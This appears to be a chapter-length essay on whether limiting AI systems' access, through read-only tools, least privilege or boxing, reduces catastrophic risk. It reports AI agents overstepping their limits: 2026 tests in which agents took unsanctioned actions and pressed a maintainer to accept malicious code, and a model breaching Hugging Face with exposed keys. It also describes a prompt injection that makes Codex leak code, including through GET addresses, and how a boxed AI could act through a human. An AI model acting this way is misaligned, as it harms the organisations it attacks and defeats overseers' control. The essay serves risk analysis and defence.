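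On average, the models recommended nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues warn against calling this difference a bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. The added sentences about survival and a major nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear recommendations significantly for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

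### Whether the advice would make things worse

Like uplift, the danger from an AI adviser depends on the alternative, which here is the human advice it replaces. Jensen and colleagues didn't give their scenarios to human experts, so their figures can't show whether the models are more reckless than the people who advise leaders now. But they cite a war game between the United States and China, with no nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

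Human judgment is not a very steady standard either. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports online survey experiments that found no general human approach to nuclear weapons in war, because much depended on the context and the person. It cautions against assuming that leaders would avoid using nuclear weapons in a deep crisis. A calm adviser might therefore save a leader from a terrible decision. In the benchmark, Gemini recommended no escalation in 58 per cent of its answers, more than any other model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

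Bad advice is harmless if nobody follows it, but people tend to rely too much on a machine's recommendation, which is called *automation bias*. *AI nuclear integration* describes an experiment that put 113 people in a position like Petrov's. After four practice rounds, they saw early-warning data that did not look especially alarming, while an AI system put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 per cent and recommended striking first. They had one minute and 45 seconds to decide. *AI nuclear integration* takes the results as support for the worry that automation bias could make AI dangerous even with a human in charge, though the participants were answering a survey, which is very different from ordering a nuclear strike.

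People may not always defer to machines. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* found that, in realistic simulations of moral choices on the battlefield, people may not take an AI system's information into account at all. Petrov also didn't defer to a machine, though years of good advice from machines could make such independence rarer.

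Even a small effect could matter over time. If bad advice added one percentage point to the chance of nuclear use in each serious crisis, the chance that it would cause nuclear use at least once in ten crises would be nearly 10 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰). The one-point figure is invented, and the true effect could as easily be negative if AI advisers turned out to be more careful than human ones. A single strike on a military base might kill far fewer than a million people, although the retaliation could kill many more.

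This route needs no robots, laboratory or write access, and the leader already has the weapons. But it requires a user who commands a nuclear arsenal, and a chatbot with 300 million users may never advise one. The risk therefore depends much more on what a few governments do than on how many people use AI.

### Robots that an AI could use

The other requirements may become easier to meet as machines that software can control become more common. In a later RAND paper, *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) count millions of robots already in use, including self-driving cars, drones and machines in homes and businesses. They cite a forecast that the number of people using AI tools each month, more than 300 million in 2024, will double by 2028. They also cite a judgment that widespread use of humanoid robots within a decade looks "increasingly feasible", though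 they acknowledge that many problems remain in making robots generally capable.

Vermeer and colleagues worry most that many robots may share the same flaw. An attacker who found it could take over a huge number of machines at once, and they write that millions of robots might be only "a software update away" from serving an enemy. In one of their scenarios, drones and driverless vehicles carry explosives to the oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other vehicles block the roads to keep emergency services away. About a million people live or work in the area. The attack would be a national disaster and a catastrophe under Californian law, but it would probably not kill millions unless an attacker repeated it in many places.

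An AI in arrangement B could not send the malicious update, but it could explain the flaw to a user who wanted to exploit it. The more robots there were, the more dangerous that explanation would be, even if nobody gave the AI any new access.

Most of these machines would do much less to free an AI from human upkeep. A driverless car can block a road, but it can't repair a power station or make a computer chip. That would take robots with skilled hands that could move from one job to another. Vermeer and colleagues think the most serious risk would come from combining such robots with an AI that matches human intellectual ability. Among other measures, they recommend that manufacturers favour specialised robots over general ones. A robot that can only pick strawberries is of little use to an attacker and even less use for running a data centre. But factories short of workers would most like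 to buy general-purpose robots, and Vermeer and colleagues found few ways, if any, to restrict combining these robots with such an AI without some economic cost.

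## How far limits on access reduce the danger

Vermeer and colleagues propose making robots less dangerous by limiting what each one can do. Developers can also limit what an AI can reach, and how much this helps depends on which routes to harm the limit removes. The table shows how each of the four arrangements affects five routes. "Closed" means the AI can't use the route while the arrangement holds. "Narrowed" means it can, but with much less reach than in D. "Open" means the limit makes little difference.

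| Arrangement | Direct intrusion into computers | Persuasion | Help to willing users | Self-fulfilling prediction | Direct control of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (stored copy, no readers) | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| B (stored copy, answers to people) | Closed | Narrowed | Open | Open | Closed |
| C (live read access, answers to people) | Narrowed | Narrowed | Open | Open | Narrowed |
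| D (write access) | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |

Intrusion is marked "closed" in row B even though programmers often run code that a chatbot has written, sometimes without reading it, and that code could attack other computers. Nothing happens until a person runs the code, so this harm belongs under persuasion, or under help if the programmer wanted an attack. If the owner installs software that automatically runs the AI's code on outside systems, the AI has write access and the arrangement is D. Similarly, settings that the AI suggests for a factory controller take effect only if an engineer enters them.

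In row C, the cells for intrusion and equipment depend on how much of a request the AI can write. Some attacks on websites are GET requests with specially written addresses that cause flawed software on the server to reveal or change data, so blocking POST requests doesn't stop them. WebGPT had little opportunity for such an attack because it could only search and follow existing links. An AI has much more opportunity if its browsing tool lets it type any address.

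The ratings in the persuasion column are the most debatable. "Narrowed" seems fairer than "open" for B and C because an AI in either case still can't choose whom it talks to, pay people or carry out threats. But one could argue for "open", since the AI systems that outdid debaters and canvassers used only conversation.

An AI limited to a stored copy of the web could still help willing users. The copy would be nearly as useful to a would-be poisoner as the live web, though that doesn't mean he would succeed. In D, an agent could also order his materials for him. A self-fulfilling prediction needs only a reader who reacts to it, so no limit on access short of A affects it. The oracle designs that address this problem change how the system is trained or which answers people see.

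Limiting an AI's access therefore helps most against plans in which the AI itself operates machines. Nearly every account of how an AI could cause extinction involves such a plan. The limit helps much less against harm that happens through people, such as an expert who wants a pathogen or a leader who trusts a false forecast.

### Least privilege

*Least privilege*, a general rule in computer security, means giving each person or program only the access its task needs. An AI that summarises a user's email from this week needs to read those messages, but it doesn't need to read last year's or send any. The rule allows finer distinctions than the choice between C and D, such as letting an agent post to only one site.

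Willison's *Codex agent internet access* describes settings of this sort in Codex, an OpenAI agent that writes software. When OpenAI added internet access to Codex, it left the feature off by default. Users who turned it on could choose which sites Codex might contact, and could restrict it to the methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which aren't meant to change anything.

OpenAI's documentation gives an example of what could otherwise go wrong. A user tells Codex to fix a reported bug, but the bug report includes a command that sends the user's latest code to an outside address. Codex runs the command and leaks the code. The restriction on methods would block this command because it uses POST. An attacker could instead put the stolen code into the address of a GET request, and then only the list of permitted sites would help. Willison thought OpenAI's approach looked sensible but noted that the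 default list contained 71 sites, any of which might offer a way to get data out.

Least privilege removes only the access a task doesn't need, so any danger in the access it does need remains. For example, a chemist's assistant has to be able to discuss chemistry. The principle can also make malicious users harder to recognise. An AI could better judge what users meant to do with its answers if it knew a great deal about them, but giving it that much personal information would violate least privilege and create a new risk of leaks.

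### Power without intelligence, and the reverse

Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, make the fullest case for limiting what AI systems can do and not only their goals. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that we should worry about power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. They doubt that anyone can define intelligence well enough to compare species, let alone measure it on a single scale. Modern and prehistoric humans have very similar bodies and brains, but only modern humans can alter the climate, because they have better knowledge and tools.

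Narayanan and Kapoor describe losing control of AI as a two-step process in which greater capability gives a system more power, and enough power leads to a loss of control. They would prevent the first step. They think an extremely capable system could still have little power if people limited what it was connected to. People who fear superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone could prevent this step, so they concentrate on giving AI systems the right aims.

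Besides least privilege, they recommend audits, monitoring, reversible actions, and circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. They have much less faith in requiring a human to approve every action. The human tends to start approving actions without checking them, or else the company loses business to a rival that doesn't require approval.

Arrangement B is a hard test for this argument because the AI can act only through its readers, and it might persuade them to do a lot for it. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They wrote before the experiments with debaters and canvassers, but those results don't refute the prediction. It concerns sacrifices that people would normally refuse to make, and none of the later experiments asked for one. Narayanan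 and Kapoor had already criticised a study in which participants could give up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity willingly.

The paper's argument applies less well to the open cells in row B. The paper leaves out military AI, so it doesn't address a head of government who consults an AI during a nuclear crisis. And a user who wants to kill people has some power of his own, which no limit on the AI's connections will take away.

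Against that user, Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on defences outside the AI. An AI that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so they rely on email filters, browser warnings and staff training. They would deal with biological weapons mainly by screening what people buy. This fits the means premise well, since good advice can't replace a material that nobody will sell to the user.

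*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposite view. It argues that an AI buried under a dozen metres of concrete would be safe but useless, like one in arrangement A. If its owners let it talk to one person, Alice, hoping she would build the new technology it describes, she would have to do many things she doesn't understand. The AI would then be acting in the world through her, and it wouldn't have to trick her, because her job would be to follow its instructions.

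Yudkowsky thinks that a sufficiently clever AI could also manipulate a suspicious gatekeeper. He once played the AI in a private chat and won $20 by persuading the other player to let him out. One game for $20 is weak evidence of how trained staff would act when guarding a machine they believe to be dangerous, though such an AI might be more persuasive than a human.

The argument about Alice is the better one, but it depends on how well she can check her instructions. If the AI gives her a mathematical proof in a suitable form, ordinary software can check every line, so she doesn't have to trust the AI. If it gives her a drug, a trial will show whether patients recover but perhaps not what happens to them ten years later. If it gives her plans for a machine based on principles no human understands, she can only find out what the machine does by switching it on. A confined AI could still do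 a lot of useful work that people can check at least partly, so it need not be "safe but useless". But the inventions that people most want from a superintelligence may well be the hardest to check.

Limits on access can also influence which AI a company builds. A company can get the same amount of useful work from a weaker AI with wide access or a stronger one with narrow access. One side in a dispute over WebGPT argued that the weaker AI is safer, because an AI clever enough to do serious harm with web access could probably do it without, and confining it would be precarious when a single lapse could be disastrous. The other side replied that even a partial limit helps, since it makes it harder for an AI to learn to manipulate people.

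The first side seems right about help to willing users. A would-be poisoner benefits far more from a cleverer adviser than from one that can click on links. But a company can accept a less useful product instead of making up for lost access with a cleverer model, and then the limit makes the product safer, even if only slightly.

### What no program can decide

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) shows that no program can decide, for every possible program and input, whether running that program on that input will harm people. Some people take this as proof that confining a superintelligence is impossible. The result builds on the *halting problem*, which Alan Turing studied in the 1930s.

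1. Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program *T* and input *I*, whether *T* will eventually stop or run for ever.
2. Suppose somebody had a perfect harm checker, which could always tell whether a program would harm people.
3. We could then write a new program that runs *T* on *I* and, if *T* ever stops, does something harmful. Running *T* is itself harmless.
4. The new program does harm only if *T* stops. By asking the checker about the new program, we would learn whether *T* stops, which Turing proved that no program can always tell us. So the perfect checker can't exist.

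The result from Alfonseca and colleagues limits how well anyone can predict a machine's behaviour, but it doesn't show that restricting access fails. They call a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Containment in this sense requires telling harmful actions from harmless ones. A fixed limit, such as a tool that blocks every POST request, doesn't require predicting what any request would lead to, because it blocks the harmless ones too.

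The proof even relies on isolation. Running *T* is harmless in the third step because a Turing machine (the idealised computer in the proof) "is isolated from the external world", as Alfonseca and colleagues put it. They accept that people could isolate a superintelligence completely, but object that this would mean giving up its benefits. The title of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, is much broader than the theorem supports, although the release also mentions the option of cutting the AI off from the internet, which would make it less useful.

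*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, raises a different objection. It points out that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas engineers work on particular ones. No procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem can still be proved. Similarly, anyone can predict the behavior of a program that only prints "I am not dangerous" and stops.

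Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this. They assumed that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, and argued that an AI simple enough for engineers to verify would be no use against epidemics or poverty. CSER replied that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want it to solve aren't arbitrary either. That is a reasonable reply to a claim of impossibility, but it is less reassuring about real systems. CSER accepts that complex programs may still be very hard to predict in practice.

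The theorem has some bearing on arrangement B, where a company might use a second program to read each answer and block the harmful ones. Alfonseca and colleagues expect even the best checks to have a small rate of error. But a filter can be designed to block too much rather than too little. If it blocked every answer about chemistry, it would stop all the recipes for nerve agents, but also many harmless answers, such as help with homework. A more selective filter faces a problem unrelated to the theorem, because whether a truthful answer leads to harm depends partly on who reads it.

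### Whether the limits last

Even a good limit protects people only while it is in place. In 2021, WebGPT could search and read the web. Codex writes and runs code, and OpenAI later gave it the option of using the internet. Developers have a reason to loosen limits, because a program that can find and book a cheap flight is more useful than one that can only find it.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that sceptics used to think nobody would be foolish enough to give an advanced AI much freedom. Companies now connect their models to email, photographs and calendars because this makes money. Smaller firms tend to connect a new model to every tool they can find as soon as the model is available, so a developer's own restraint may not reduce the danger much.

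The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, gave agents open internet access in 122 test runs in 2026. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). One agent pressed a human maintainer to accept malicious code, but he refused. The agents did not break out of their test environment. They were in arrangement D because AISI had let them post as well as read.

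According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic and OpenAI had also disclosed that their models had hacked several organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes a string of such disclosures about models attempting cybersecurity tests. Such tests require a model to run programs and attack systems, so its access is much closer to D than to C.

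One of the organisations was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI said its own models were responsible for that breach, according to CyberScoop (2026). The agent could run code, and according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* (2026), it then relied mostly on exposed passwords and keys. As part of the remedy, SANS, a security training organisation, recommends least privilege, which means giving each user or program only the access it needs.

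None of these failures is evidence against read-only access, because the systems could do much more than read. Of the 2026 incidents, only the posts on the dormant wiki may be evidence against it, and it is still unclear what access those agents were supposed to have. The breach of Hugging Face shows that a test environment can fail to contain an agent that runs code. This is a reason to check any boundary before relying on it, but an AI that can't run code has far fewer ways to attack one.

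The principle of least privilege also applies to the AISI case. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like those a capable human attacker would have. Downloading tools mostly takes GET requests to a few sites. Allowing only those requests would have blocked the agents' ordinary ways of posting code and messages, though it would have made the test less realistic. AISI acknowledges that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved, which is the mistake the WebGPT paper had warned against. AISI now requires a justification before an evaluation gets internet access.

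Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces, with help from regulators, to keep most companies from giving AI too much access, because a poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and did well, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. They also expect that an AI will have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, grants that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but calls it "deeply wrong" to see AI as a tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs.

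The example of cars is less reassuring for an AI that gives advice. When a driverless car hits somebody, people know at once which company built it. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where researchers still argue about which harms the companies caused and the market has not corrected the problem. The harm from bad advice, spread across thousands of private decisions, seems closer to that of social media. A few highly visible failures might persuade companies to restrict agents that act, but change little for advisers in arrangement B.

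A limit must also hold at every company that has a dangerous system. Suppose there are 20 such companies, and each has a 2 per cent chance per year of giving its system write access. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them keep the limit for five years is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13,

or 13 per cent. These figures are invented, and competition could make them worse, since a company that sees its rivals getting ready to sell agents has more reason to do the same. If a law cut each company's yearly chance to 0.2 per cent, the chance that the limit held everywhere would rise to 82 per cent, but the law would have to apply in every country with a company capable of building such a system.
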